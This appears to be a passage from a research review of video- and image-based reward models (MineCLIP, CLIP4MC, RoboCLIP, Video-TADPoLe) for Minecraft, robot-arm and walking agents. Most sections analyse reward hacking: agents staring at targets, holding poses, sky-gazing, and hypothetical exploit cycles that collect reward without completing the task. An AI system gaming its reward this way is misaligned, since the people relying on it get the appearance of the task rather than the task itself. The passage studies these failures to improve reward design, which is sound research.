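The appendix to the MineDojo paper reports that when a task involved a stationary object, such as a portal, using MineCLIP's raw probability as the reward could lead the agent to stare at the object without moving closer or interacting with it. Scoring sixteen frames together did not prevent this, because a steady view of a portal matches "find a nether portal" well. The sentence describes a place to reach and hardly any movement.

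Fan and colleagues' remedy was DELTA, which gives no further reward once the score stops rising. They report that it worked better for objects that stay in place. This is slightly surprising, because the creative tasks had no bonus that could outweigh the reward for staring, and without one, rewarding changes in the score ranks long-run behaviours in the same order as rewarding the raw score at every step. DELTA probably helped the agent learn by rewarding it at the moment the view improves, which makes it easier to connect the reward with the movement that caused it. If the score did not rise at all on the way to the portal, DELTA, like the raw score, would give the agent no reason to approach.

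On the animal tasks, for which the team published a direct comparison, DELTA performed much worse than DIRECT. Success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% with DIRECT to 0% with DELTA, milking from 64.5% to 7.6%, shearing from 12.1% to 1.8%, and hunting a sheep from 8.1% to 0%. When a cow wanders out of view, DELTA penalizes the agent for the fall in the score, whatever the agent did, while DIRECT only stops giving the reward. Successive windows also share fifteen of their sixteen frames, so the score changes little from one step to the next, and the change is hard to distinguish from noise. Apart from the bonus, the DELTA agents may have had little to learn from, and their results are close to those of agents that received only the bonus.

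MineCLIP's use of whole clips also caused a problem that frame scorers largely avoid. Early in training, the policy switched rapidly between movements and camera turns, which produced jerky and disorienting video. MineCLIP had learned from smooth human play, and its scores became much less reliable on this footage. The team added a smoothing loss that penalises abrupt changes in the policy's action probabilities $\pi_t$:

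$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal W|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal W|-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t \,\Vert\, \pi_{t-|\mathcal W|+i}\big)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The team used a window size of $|\mathcal W| = 3$, so the loss compares the current probabilities with those of the previous two steps. Smoothing addresses scoring errors on clumsy footage and is not a defence against exploits. It could even make staring more likely, since holding the camera steady is the easiest way to produce smooth video, though this is a guess.

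### Distance and the weak approach signal

According to two later papers, MineCLIP's reward does not reliably guide the agent towards its target. In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the MineDojo agent on three tasks in open grassland. It succeeded in 0% of episodes at collecting wood and in 1% each at hunting cows and hunting sheep. They attribute these low success rates to a reward that does not consistently rise as the agent approaches its target.

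That explanation would also account for the gap between their 1% at hunting cows and Fan and colleagues' 83.5%. Fan and colleagues placed the animals near the agent, where it could hit one by chance and collect the bonus. In Cai and colleagues' grassland, the agent had to explore to find targets that were further away, so a score that hardly depends on distance would give it no guidance for most of the episode. The two experiments also differ in other ways, and Cai and colleagues did not run an experiment to isolate the weak approach signal they propose as the cause.

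Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared MineCLIP's reward at frames 25, 35 and 45 of one cow-milking episode, as the agent walked up to the cow. The reward went up and down without tracking the distance. They also report that agents trained on it tended to "stare at" the target from afar. Fan and colleagues had described this behaviour for objects that stay in place and considered DIRECT well suited to animals. Jiang and Lu's account suggests that the behaviour also occurs with animals.

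Their replacement, which they call the focal reward, uses only one frame. They altered MineCLIP's image encoder so that it gives a separate vector for each small patch of the picture. Comparing these vectors with the target's name and a list of other objects gives a map $m$ of the probability that the target appears in each patch. They then weight the map by a bell-shaped function $k$ that peaks at the centre of the view, and average over its $H\times W$ patches:

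$$r_t = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,k_{ij}$$

The reward is large when the target looks big and is in the middle of the view, where the agent has to aim to use a tool on it. Jiang and Lu report that agents learned several difficult skills with this reward that they failed to learn with MineCLIP's.

In these experiments, a single-frame score beat a clip score built from the same network. This does not show that single frames are better in general, because the focal reward contains a lot of extra knowledge about what helps in Minecraft. The focal reward also ignores the verb, so "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" produce the same reward, and an agent could earn a lot of it just by standing in front of a cow.

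### CLIP4MC and the size of the target

In *CLIP4MC*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2023) identified the same fault and tried two different fixes. They found that MineCLIP gives similarly high scores whenever the target is in view, so an agent that can score well from far away has little incentive to approach.

The first version of CLIP4MC added a motion encoder, which combined the vectors of pairs of frames at several time intervals so that the network had to represent changes between frames. The score was the average of the clip vector's and the motion vector's cosine similarities with the sentence. Over six tasks and five training runs, agents trained on this score generally did better than those trained on MineCLIP, although the two were about equal at picking a leaf. In screenshots from two tasks, the new score tended to rise as the agent approached its target, though not always.

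Two of the six tasks were to find a cow or a sheep, and the agent succeeded only if the animal was in view and less than three blocks away. Because looking from a distance was not enough, these tasks are better evidence of whether the agent approached its target than the portal results, where MineCLIP itself determined success.

The same experiments showed that a model can match videos to sentences better without being a better reward. A simpler version of the motion encoder, with only one time interval, ranked the right result first in 12.3% of searches, compared with 11.9% for the full version, but the full version produced more successful agents. An agent needs scores that separate the early and late stages of the same event, and searches don't test this because they only require separating clips of different events.

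A revised version of the paper dropped the motion encoder and put the target's apparent size into the training. The researchers treat size as a stand-in for progress, since an object takes up more of the picture as the agent gets closer. They estimate it in four steps:

1. Compare each patch of a frame with the name of the object in the caption.
2. Keep the patches that match this object better than any other on their list, provided the match is strong enough.
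3. Find the largest connected group of these patches.
4. Draw the smallest box around the group and take its area.

CLIP4MC's contrastive training swaps matching and mismatched captions with a probability that rises as the target gets smaller in the frame, but never exceeds one half. A clip of a distant cow therefore often counts as a mismatch for its own caption, and the network learns to score such clips lower than clips in which the cow fills the view. The scorer still takes sixteen frames as input, but this change teaches it only about distance and adds nothing about movement.

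The team tested the revised scorer on eight tasks, with four training runs each. They used reinforcement learning without self-imitation or action smoothing, and gave the policy a memory of earlier steps. Memory suits a reward that depends on past frames, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning methods, calls a non-Markovian reward. The agent received 100 for true success, plus 0.1 times the DIRECT reward.

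The most striking result was in hunting a chicken, where the agent trained on MineCLIP kept looking at the sky and never succeeded, while the one trained on CLIP4MC succeeded in 26.1% of episodes. If the sky scored well for "hunt a chicken", the MineCLIP agent was using a scene exploit, which it could maintain by holding the same view, as with a static exploit. This can't be concluded from the behaviour alone, because an agent that has learned nothing useful can also end up looking upwards.

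In either case, sky-gazing did not maximize the agent's reward. With the usual discount of 0.99, even a perfect score held for a whole 500-step episode would add up to less than 10 when multiplied by 0.1, compared with 100 for a kill. The agent kept collecting the small reward because it had not discovered the large one. With a multiplier of 1, the same perfect score could have added up to 99, nearly as much as the kill. The team tried multipliers of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 with three scorers on two tasks, and 0.1 gave the best result in five of the six cases.

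The correlation between the reward and the target's size was 0.62 for the original MineCLIP, 0.66 for the same design retrained on the CLIP4MC team's own selection of clips, and 0.81 for CLIP4MC, so the new training data explains little of the rise. MineCLIP's 0.62 is compatible with the claim that it ignores distance, because a score that only registers whether the target is in view would also correlate with size if some frames do not contain the target. The rise to 0.81 mainly confirms that the training had its intended effect. The agents' success rates show whether training the reward to track size was a good idea.

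An agent could also exploit a score based on size. Under a per-step reward, the score is highest when the target fills the screen, so an agent could walk up to a cow and keep staring at it. Hunting makes this worse, because the cow runs away when hit and disappears when it dies, and both lower the score. In the team's experiments, the bonus of 100 outweighed such losses, but a designer who has no measure of true success cannot add that bonus. Any mistakes in locating the target also affect the score, since the method measures size with a similar matching of patches to words.

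Size doesn't help with tasks that have no target to approach, such as "dig a hole", where the hole doesn't exist until the agent makes it. For lack of a better measure, the team compared agents on this task by the original MineCLIP's average score. Agents trained on CLIP4MC scored well above random behaviour but below agents trained on MineCLIP. This ordering is expected, because the second group was trained on the same model used to score both, so it is weak evidence about which agents dug better holes.

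### Reuse and retesting in 2025 and 2026

Recent Minecraft research still uses MineCLIP, though not always to reward agents as they play. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) uses the encoder only to turn frames into vectors. *FOUNDER* (2025) uses the DIRECT formula as a baseline, but trains the policy on a fixed set of recorded play. That policy cannot try new behaviour and see how it scores, so it has less opportunity to find exploits than an agent that learns by playing the game.

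Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct retest in *VLM-AR3L*. They trained some agents on the attention version of MineCLIP and others on ordinary CLIP applied to single frames. Both groups received a reward at every step, with no bonus for true success. The table shows success rates in per cent, with standard errors.

| Task | CLIP, one frame | MineCLIP, sixteen frames | True success only | Chen and colleagues' method |
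|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fight a spider | 59 ± 16 | 11 ± 9 | 84 ± 10 | 85 ± 5 |
| Milk a cow | 37 ± 0 | 31 ± 9 | 37 ± 1 | 95 ± 0 |
| Shear a sheep | 40 ± 16 | 20 ± 0 | 47 ± 9 | 70 ± 10 |
| Hunt a cow | 2 ± 2 | 9 ± 8 | 15 ± 13 | 52 ± 2 |

The single-frame scorer did better on three of the four tasks, although only the spider result shows a difference clearly larger than the errors. This reverses the order in Fan and colleagues' results, where CLIP never succeeded at these tasks. The reversal is a poor basis for preferring single frames, because each figure comes from three training runs with five test episodes each, taken at the best point in training. Chen and colleagues also left out self-imitation and used MineCLIP's raw output for the task sentence as the reward instead of the DIRECT formula. In Fan and colleagues' own test, a smaller change to the formula reduced success at cow hunting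 from 83.5% to zero.

The retest weakens the claim that training a reward model on Minecraft videos and giving it sixteen frames is enough to make its reward dependable. Without the bonus, MineCLIP's agents did worse on every task than agents that received only the true success signal. These are success rates, so they do not show whether the agents stared, wandered or did something else.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well each scorer could identify which of two images was closer to the goal, using 100 pairs per task. MineCLIP was right 39% to 56% of the time and CLIP 50% to 64%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Still images are an unfair test of a model trained on video clips, but the result agrees with the earlier complaints that MineCLIP's score is a poor measure of progress.

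Their own method uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general vision-language model from Google, to compare pairs of frames from the agent's recent play, and trains two smaller networks on its choices. One network rates the current frame. The other compares it with the frame from sixteen steps earlier and gives a reward of 1 for a clear improvement, −1 for a clear decline and 0 otherwise. The agent receives an equal mix of the two networks' rewards. Because the comparisons keep coming from the agent's own footage, the networks may be able to correct their scores for views that the policy has begun to favour.

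An agent that stares steadily gets no reward from the second network, much as it gets no further reward under DELTA. Yet these agents milked cows in 95% of test episodes and hunted them in 52%, so rewarding change can work with moving animals. DELTA probably failed on such tasks more because MineCLIP's scores were noisy, or because it compared windows only one step apart, than because rewarding change is a bad principle.

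Agents might be able to exploit the second network's reward because it ignores the size of each change. Suppose an agent walks slowly towards a cow for sixty steps, with each frame clearly better than the one sixteen steps before, and then abruptly turns away. It would gain about 1 per step for most of the approach and lose 1 per step for only about sixteen steps after turning, so repeating the cycle would increase its total reward. The 95% success rate at milking suggests that the agents did not learn to do this on that task.

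## Robot arms rewarded once per episode by RoboCLIP

MineCLIP scored a short window of play at every step. RoboCLIP, which Sontakke and colleagues published a year later, scores the whole episode and gives a single reward at the end. A robot can no longer collect reward at every step by standing still, and the scored video includes both the start and the finish. If this makes static exploits less rewarding, RoboCLIP's robots are a good place to look for other kinds of exploit.

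### From 128 steps to one reward

RoboCLIP reduces each 128-step episode to 32 frames, which the video network S3D encodes as a vector $z^v$. S3D also encodes the task as a vector $z^d$, using its text encoder if the task is given as a sentence and its video encoder if it is given as a video demonstration. The reward is the dot product of the two vectors.

Despite its name, RoboCLIP uses S3D rather than CLIP. S3D was trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, with text describing them. The collection contains no footage of robots handling objects, but Sontakke and colleagues hoped that its variety of actors, rooms and camera angles would teach S3D to recognise an action whoever performs it.

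Thinning the video can hide short events such as a quick tap on a button, because S3D receives only every fourth step if the 32 frames are evenly spaced. Some information about speed is also lost, because a demonstration of any length becomes 32 frames too. But if a robot closes a drawer and then reopens it, the footage includes both movements, whereas a sixteen-step window might not.

Rewarding the robot once per episode does not rule out static exploits. A robot that reaches a high-scoring position at step 40 and freezes there fills 22 of the 32 frames with the same picture, and it is penalized only if S3D gives such a video a low score. The single reward also makes learning harder, since the robot gets only one number for 128 actions.

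Leaving the product unscaled opens another route to a high reward. With $\theta$ for the angle between the vectors,

$$z^d\cdot z^v = \lVert z^d\rVert\,\lVert z^v\rVert\cos\theta.$$

The task fixes $\lVert z^d\rVert$, but the agent can raise either the length of the episode vector or its cosine with $z^d$. An episode vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5 scores higher than one of length 5 with a cosine of 0.9, although it is the worse match. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that RoboCLIP's raw rewards differed by up to three orders of magnitude between videos of the same task, even among successful demonstrations. They did not separate length from angle, so it is unclear how much of this variation an agent could use.

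### Results in Meta-World and Franka Kitchen

Most of the experiments took place in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table. Before training anything, Sontakke and colleagues checked whether S3D worked on video from the simulator. For each task, they recorded ten videos with varying true reward and correlated that reward with S3D's scores for several sentences. The correct sentence always gave the highest correlation. The sentences included both "robot closing green drawer" and "robot opening green drawer", so S3D seems to have distinguished direction of motion to some extent, though ten videos per task is a small sample.

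They then trained policies from sentences alone on three tasks: closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The main baselines were GAIL and AIRL, two methods that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. Each received one demonstration, given as exact simulator positions instead of video. Before any training on the true reward, RoboCLIP's policies earned more than twice as much of it as these baselines on every task, and the team reports that RoboCLIP's policies completed the tasks.

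In Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen, the team replaced the sentence with a single video of the task done in the same kitchen. The tasks were to move a kettle, open a sliding cabinet and open a hinged one. The true reward depends only on how close the object is to its goal, so a policy gets no credit for hovering near the object. The baselines mostly failed to touch the objects, while RoboCLIP's policies completed all three tasks. This is fairly good evidence that a robot rewarded with a clip score can learn to complete the task itself.

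Sontakke and colleagues also tried demonstrations from outside the simulator, using cartoon clips of a hand pressing a button and opening a drawer, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge. RoboCLIP again did better than GAIL and AIRL, by a factor of two to three. They also took the vector for a video of a robot pressing a button, subtracted the vector for the text "red button" and added the one for "green drawer". A policy trained on the resulting vector closed the drawer better than one trained on the sentence alone. The movement and the object therefore seem to contribute partly separate components to S3D's score, and an agent could perhaps earn the movement component without the object component.

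Results on the harder tasks suggest this. When the reward came from a sentence or a video made outside the simulator, the arm sometimes approached the target object but failed to complete the task, as with pushing a coffee mug and opening a tap. Further training on one demonstration that included the robot's actions roughly tripled the reward and turned these partial successes into full ones.

### One last image against thirty-two frames

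One of RoboCLIP's ablations (tests that change one part of a system) is directly relevant to comparing single-frame and video scorers. Sontakke and colleagues gave CLIP only the last image of each episode, compared it with a sentence, and used the result as the reward at the end. The policies trained this way did very poorly. They suggest that CLIP recognises the objects in a picture but has no information about motion or about whether the task is complete.

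The CLIP and S3D runs used the same reward rule, but they differed in more than the number of frames. CLIP learned from still images and S3D from videos of people acting. CLIP also received a sentence, while the S3D runs it was compared with received a demonstration video. This last difference may matter most, because matching one robot video with another is easier than matching a simulated scene with words. RoboCLIP states that sentences work only where the model can handle the simulator's visuals, and it reports a check of this for S3D but not for CLIP.

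In a second ablation, an S3D network with random weights also did worse than the trained one with a single demonstration, although both received 32 frames. Pretraining therefore matters even when the number of frames stays the same, which is a reason to take the difference in training seriously. To isolate the effect of time, the team could have given S3D the last frame repeated 32 times, or given CLIP the demonstration's last frame as its target. The paper reports neither test.

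The team's explanation also doesn't quite fit the tasks. An open cabinet looks open in a single picture, so a frame scorer can recognise success without information about motion. If CLIP failed to recognise it, the more likely cause is how CLIP matches the picture to the sentence. The published results also don't show that the CLIP agents exploited their reward. The agents earned little true reward, but the paper doesn't report whether their CLIP scores rose.

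*Learning Manipulation Skills through Robot Chain-of-Thought with Sparse Failure Guidance* (2024) reports nearly the opposite result. It compared CLIP on the current image with RoboCLIP on whole trajectories, both using sentences. RoboCLIP looked promising only on the simplest tasks, while CLIP did well on taps, drawers and windows. The paper's explanation is that CLIP responds more to whether the task is complete than to how the robot moves, which is the information Sontakke and colleagues thought it lacked. This comparison is also flawed, because CLIP's agents could have had much more frequent feedback than RoboCLIP's. The two experiments therefore don't settle what effect adding frames has.

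### The copied wrist twirl

In the demonstration for the hinged cabinet, the robot twirled its wrist as it opened the door. The policy trained on that video copied the twirl and missed the correct contact point on the handle, but the motion still opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge. In the demonstration for the sliding cabinet, the robot moved in a wide arc. The policy copied the arc, missed the cabinet on its first swipe, then adjusted and reached the handle.

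Neither case is an exploit, because both cabinets ended up open. One could also call the twirl imitation, since the team specified the task with a video that contained a twirl, and the reward measured resemblance to that video. S3D had no information indicating that only the door mattered. For a user who only wants the cabinet open, the twirl is harmless, unless pushing near the hinge would damage a real door.

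The arm's twirl may have contributed more to the score than opening the cabinet did. This fits Sontakke and colleagues' suggestion that S3D may lack meaningful vectors for the kitchen, which looks unlike its training videos, but still encodes the motions. If so, an agent could exploit the reward by twirling the arm in front of a closed cabinet. One could test this by scoring three videos against the demonstration: a twirl that leaves the door closed, an opening without a twirl, and a twirl that opens the door. If the first scored higher than the second, the reward would favour the movement over completing the task. The paper does not include this test, so the twirl shows only that the score was sensitive to movement the task did not need.

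This sensitivity is probably stronger with demonstrations than with sentences. The description "robot opening cabinet" includes no twirl to copy, but it is also vague about the movement, so many different motions could match it.

The team's method of choosing policies makes such failures harder to find. It trained each policy for a fixed number of steps, then kept the checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) with the highest true reward. Suppose a policy opens the cabinet 60% of the time halfway through training, then drifts towards twirling in the air and finishes at 10%, while its RoboCLIP score rises throughout. The team would report the 60%, and the later exploit would not appear in the results, even though a user without access to the true reward would end up with the later policy.

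RoboCLIP's selection rule filters out the scorer's mistakes. Rocamonde and colleagues instead chose by the scorer's own reward for "arms crossed", which exposes such mistakes. Sontakke and colleagues list RoboCLIP's rule as a limitation and say that in real use a person would have to monitor progress. Their results are therefore best taken as evidence that good policies appear at some point during training, and they don't show what happens if training on the score continues.

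### Stopping short of the goal

RoboCLIP soon became a common baseline for new reward methods, and most later results were worse than the original ones. The teams that retested it were promoting their own methods and had little reason to tune RoboCLIP carefully. Still, they mostly got similar results with different training algorithms.

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave RoboCLIP a sentence but no demonstration. It performed poorly on three Meta-World tasks, which were opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. They say this agrees with the original paper, where RoboCLIP worked best with videos. The choice of tasks probably also contributed. In the original paper's experiments with sentences, the robot only had to close or press something, which an arm can do by moving toward the object until it hits it. To open a drawer, the arm has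 to reach the handle and then reverse direction.

Agents trained on frame scores from CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, also struggled on these three tasks. Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible in the images those models scored, so the agents can't have failed by earning reward for a pose that looked right. The researchers describe the frame scores as noisy, which is a simpler explanation.

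In *TeViR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight Meta-World tasks without any true reward, for two million steps in each of three runs. RoboCLIP failed on almost all of the tasks. When the task was to close a window, the arm moved up to the window but did not close it. They say RoboCLIP failed because a sentence can't capture the details of a complicated movement.

This behaviour fits the definition of a motion exploit if S3D scored the approach about as highly as a closed window. It could also be incomplete learning, in which the score rose during the approach and would have risen further if the window had closed, but the policy never found the next movement. A successful episode would score about the same as the approach in the first case and higher in the second, but Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison. Their own method also had more information, from three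 camera views and a video model trained on 30 expert videos per task and view.

### Demonstrations with the wrong timing

Giving RoboCLIP a demonstration does not reliably solve the problem. Huey, Wang and colleagues tested it on ten Meta-World tasks in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025), using demonstrations whose timing differed from the robot's, for instance because the expert paused for a long time before picking up a tool. RoboCLIP failed on every task, so they left it out of their main table. The best reward that matched individual frames with the demonstration averaged 0.11 of the expert's return, compared with 0.50 for their own method.

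One possible reason is that RoboCLIP reduces each video to 32 frames. If the expert stands still for most of the demonstration, most of those frames show a motionless arm, so a policy that exploited the reward by staying still would match much of the footage. Huey and colleagues do not examine this explanation.

They do prove a related point about a different scorer, dynamic time warping, which pairs the robot's frames with the demonstration's in order but lets any number of the robot's frames match the same moment. In their counterexample, an agent that gets stuck at the second of several subgoals earns the same reward as one that completes them all. A reward can therefore take the order of events into account and still be exploited by an agent that stops moving partway through the task.

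Gumbsch and colleagues tested RoboCLIP with demonstrations on four harder tasks, including fitting a nut onto a peg and closing a box. The agent had a second policy trained to imitate experts, and at each step it chose whichever policy's action it predicted would earn more reward. Success peaked at roughly 60% to 80% with the true reward, but agents trained with RoboCLIP solved none of the four tasks. The way the team adapted RoboCLIP may partly explain this failure. The training algorithm needed rewards between 0 and 1, so they rescaled RoboCLIP's scores and clipped them at the top and bottom 5% of a reference set. Any two episodes above the upper limit therefore earned the same reward, even if only one had succeeded.

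### RoboCLIP beside a true reward

The results are milder where agents also had help from the environment or a success signal. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares RoboCLIP with the environment's raw reward on four tasks. On a reaching task, RoboCLIP scored 45 ± 5 and the raw reward scored 25 ± 5. On opening a door, walking and standing, the differences between the two were within the spread between runs.

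Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative retest in *Video-Language Critic*. They trained RoboCLIP further on videos of successes and failures in 40 Meta-World tasks, then used it on six new tasks. Every agent received a true success signal with a weight of 50, and most also received a learned reward. The table gives success rates in per cent, measured at the point in training where agents trained with Meta-World's hand-written reward solve each task.

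| Reward added to true success | Frames used | Easy tasks (2) | Hard tasks (4) | All six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 39 ± 12 | 42 ± 10 | 41 ± 8 |
| RoboCLIP | 32 | 46 ± 26 | 51 ± 11 | 50 ± 12 |
| LOReL | 2 | 57 ± 21 | 60 ± 6 | 59 ± 9 |
| Alakuijala and colleagues' model | 12 | 58 ± 22 | 79 ± 8 | 72 ± 11 |

RoboCLIP may have helped a little, but the gain is within the uncertainty. LOReL, a classifier that receives only the first and last frames, did at least as well. Those two frames are enough to tell whether a drawer has moved, and LOReL's training included reversed examples labeled as wrong. The number of frames therefore did not determine the ranking. The timing of the reward also differed, since RoboCLIP gave its reward only at the end of the episode.

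As with the Minecraft bonuses, these rates are weak evidence of what RoboCLIP would reward if used alone, because the robot also received a large reward for true success. The same team tested this more directly in a second experiment. For each of ten unfamiliar tasks, they took one successful attempt and five failures in which the robot aimed at a random position, and checked which of the six scored highest. RoboCLIP picked the success 46% of the time, compared with 80% for their own model and about 17% for a random choice.

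In more than half of the comparisons, at least one failed attempt scored higher than the successful one. These false positives appeared in the clip score before any policy was optimized against it. Accuracy ranged from 88% on the best task to 4% on two others. A rate of 4% is well below chance, so on those two tasks the scorer tended to score failures above successes. An agent trained on that score alone would have an incentive to fail in whichever way scored highest, though the team did not train one to test this.

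*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with RoboCLIP, offers a general reason for such errors. A reward model that learns only from successful videos may give high rewards to failures because it has never had to tell the two apart. The paper's own model, which trains on rewound videos as well as successful ones, matched videos of unfamiliar tasks to the right instructions more clearly than RoboCLIP did. The lack of failures in HowTo100M is probably part of RoboCLIP's problem. But Alakuijala and colleagues had already added failed attempts to RoboCLIP's training as wrong answers, and it still ranked a failure first more than half the time.

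## Simulated walkers rewarded by ViCLIP and by video diffusion

Most of the robot-arm tasks end in a state that one picture can show, such as a closed drawer. Walking has no such end state because the agent has to keep moving. If clip scorers reward movement, they should do so here, and an agent that earns reward by standing still is easy to spot.

In *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog to walk, using two different methods of scoring video clips. Both methods gave a reward at every step, and the agents received no true reward.

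### Two ways to score a walking clip

The first reward, ViCLIP-RM, takes the frame-scoring method of Rocamonde and colleagues and replaces CLIP with ViCLIP, a video-text model that started from CLIP's weights. With $F$ for the video encoder, $g$ for the text encoder and $o_{t+1}$ for the frame that follows the action at step $t$, the reward is the cosine similarity between eight frames and the sentence $\ell$:

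$$r_t = \cos\big(F(o_{t-6},\dots,o_{t+1}),\, g(\ell)\big).$$

The second, Video-TADPoLe, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures or video by removing noise. In training, such a network receives pictures with random noise added and learns to predict the noise, sometimes with a caption to help and sometimes without. Luo and colleagues use a finished model of this kind as a judge. They add noise $\epsilon_0$ to the agent's footage, which gives noisy footage $\tilde o$, and have the model predict the noise twice, once without the sentence and once with it. They then compute two quantities:

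$$A = \lVert \hat\epsilon(\tilde o, \ell) - \hat\epsilon(\tilde o)\rVert^2, \qquad R = \lVert \hat\epsilon(\tilde o) - \epsilon_0\rVert^2 - \lVert \hat\epsilon(\tilde o,\ell) - \epsilon_0\rVert^2.$$

$A$ measures how much the sentence changes the prediction. $R$ measures how much closer the sentence brings the prediction to the true noise, and it is negative if the sentence makes the prediction worse.

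The basic version, TADPoLe, does this for single frames. Video-TADPoLe applies a text-to-video model, AnimateDiff, to a sliding window of $n$ frames. Each frame falls into $n$ windows, at a different position in each, and its reward is the average over them:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\operatorname{symlog}(2000\,A_{t,i}) + \operatorname{symlog}(200\,R_{t,i})\Big].$$

Here $A_{t,i}$ and $R_{t,i}$ are the values for frame $o_{t+1}$ when it is the $i$-th frame in the window, and $\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(1+|x|)$ compresses large values. The reward for an action therefore depends partly on later frames.

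$A$ is an odd measure of match because it records how much the sentence changes the model's prediction but ignores the direction of the change. Luo and colleagues reason that the model does "extra work" when it recognises something in the noisy picture that the sentence describes. But a sentence can also change the prediction when it doesn't fit. Given footage of a collapsed dog and the prompt "a dog walking", the image model's prediction shifted towards an upright dog. $R$ should catch such cases, because an upright dog is a poor reconstruction of a collapsed one. With very little noise, $A$ can even fall as the match improves.

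The team used more noise for video than for single frames. Each frame in a window gets its own noise, so the model can fill in a very noisy patch from a cleaner copy in a neighbouring frame. This should help the model most when nothing moves, because the window then contains $n$ noisy copies of the same picture. The model would then rely less on the sentence, and $A$ would shrink. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, Video-TADPoLe rewards a held pose less for a reason that has little to do with recognising walking.

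### The frozen dog and the sideways humanoid

Both bodies come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of physics simulations. Each agent trained for two million steps, in 300-step episodes that always began from the same joint positions. The prompts were "a person walking" and "a dog walking". Luo and colleagues report the policy from the end of training, so an exploit that appeared late would show up in their results, unlike in RoboCLIP's.

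The table shows the true walking reward, which is at most 300 per episode. Where the paper reports a standard deviation over five training runs, the table lists it after ±.

| Source of reward | Frames per score | Humanoid | Dog |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LIV | 1 | 0.65 | 16.9 |
| ViCLIP-RM | 8 | 25.5 ± 40.5 | 14.7 ± 9.8 |
| Video-TADPoLe | best of 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 145.6 ± 48.2 | 60.2 ± 8.8 |
| Text2Reward | none | 3.4 | 63.2 |
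| True reward | – | 275.1 ± 9.2 | 280.1 ± 3.1 |

The dog trained on ViCLIP struck a pose and held it, even though each score was based on eight frames. This looks like the static exploit that clip scorers were supposed to prevent, but the paper doesn't report ViCLIP's scores for either the held pose or a walking dog, which we would need to be sure. If the walking dog scored higher, ViCLIP ranked the two correctly and the policy never found the better behaviour.

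The humanoid learned to take steps, but it moved sideways with an unnaturally lopsided posture. Luo and colleagues showed videos of the final policies to 25 paid raters with no special training. Most accepted the ViCLIP humanoid as matching "a person walking", and most rejected the ViCLIP dog. The humanoid's gait probably shouldn't count as a motion exploit, since the prompt doesn't specify direction or posture and stepping sideways is a kind of walking. Still, 84% of raters found the Video-TADPoLe humanoid more natural, and 76% preferred its dog.

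The stepping humanoid may also be atypical. The five runs varied widely, with a mean of 25.5 and a spread of 40.5. One run near 100 and four below 10 would fit those figures, so the description of sideways steps may apply to only one or two runs.

The true reward also measures walking imperfectly, because it gives some credit for standing upright without moving. Text2Reward, which has a language model write the reward as code that reads the simulator's sensors, scored 63.2 on the dog, slightly more than Video-TADPoLe. But raters rejected Text2Reward's dog and accepted Video-TADPoLe's, which appeared to take steps. A score around 60 could therefore come from quite different behaviours.

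### Why LIV is a poor control

LIV, the only single-frame scorer in the table, did worse than ViCLIP on the humanoid and about as well on the dog, where the difference was well within ViCLIP's spread. Taken at face value, these results mean that scoring eight frames instead of one helped the humanoid but not the dog.

But the LIV model was a version of CLIP trained further on videos of robot demonstrations, which could have made it worse at recognising people and dogs. ViCLIP was trained further on a broad collection of captioned video. Either difference could explain the humanoid result, even if the extra frames made no difference. A cleaner control would be ordinary CLIP, or ViCLIP given one frame repeated eight times. The team tested ordinary CLIP on "a person standing", where it scored 247.1, compared with 287.7 for the true reward, but published no walking result for CLIP.

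The comparison between the two clip scorers has a different weakness, because Luo and colleagues chose Video-TADPoLe's weights, 2000 and 200, by checking how well the humanoid stood and walked according to the true reward. Swapping the two weights reduced the humanoid's walking reward from 226.3 to 2.7, and removing the symlog step reduced it to 4.6. They also picked the best window length for each task. ViCLIP-RM used plain cosine similarity and the eight frames that ViCLIP's developers recommend. Some of Video-TADPoLe's large lead probably comes from this tuning, which a user without a true reward couldn't repeat.

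The 226.3 is well above the 145.6 in the main table, although the settings appear to be the same. The team warns that results vary a lot between runs because the method draws new noise at every step. Video-TADPoLe's score and the true reward rose together during training, with no sign of the score rising late in training while the walking got worse. The paper has no matching curve for ViCLIP.

### Longer windows and the pull of the noun

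Luo and colleagues found that Video-TADPoLe's agents did consistently worse with windows of eight frames or more, even though a longer window should make movement easier to judge. These agents learned a coherent motion and repeated it, but their poses matched the sentence less well.

This could be a motion exploit. AnimateDiff was trained on video to generate smooth, plausible motion, and a longer window may make the reward depend more on whether the motion is plausible than on whether it matches the sentence. An agent could then earn a good score with any regular movement. Alternatively, averaging each reward over eight windows may make it harder for the agent to learn the effect of each action. The paper gives no scores for the individual window lengths, so we can't tell whether the badly matched motions scored highly or the agents learned less. Those scores would also have included $n=1$,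 allowing a direct comparison of one frame with several using the same network.

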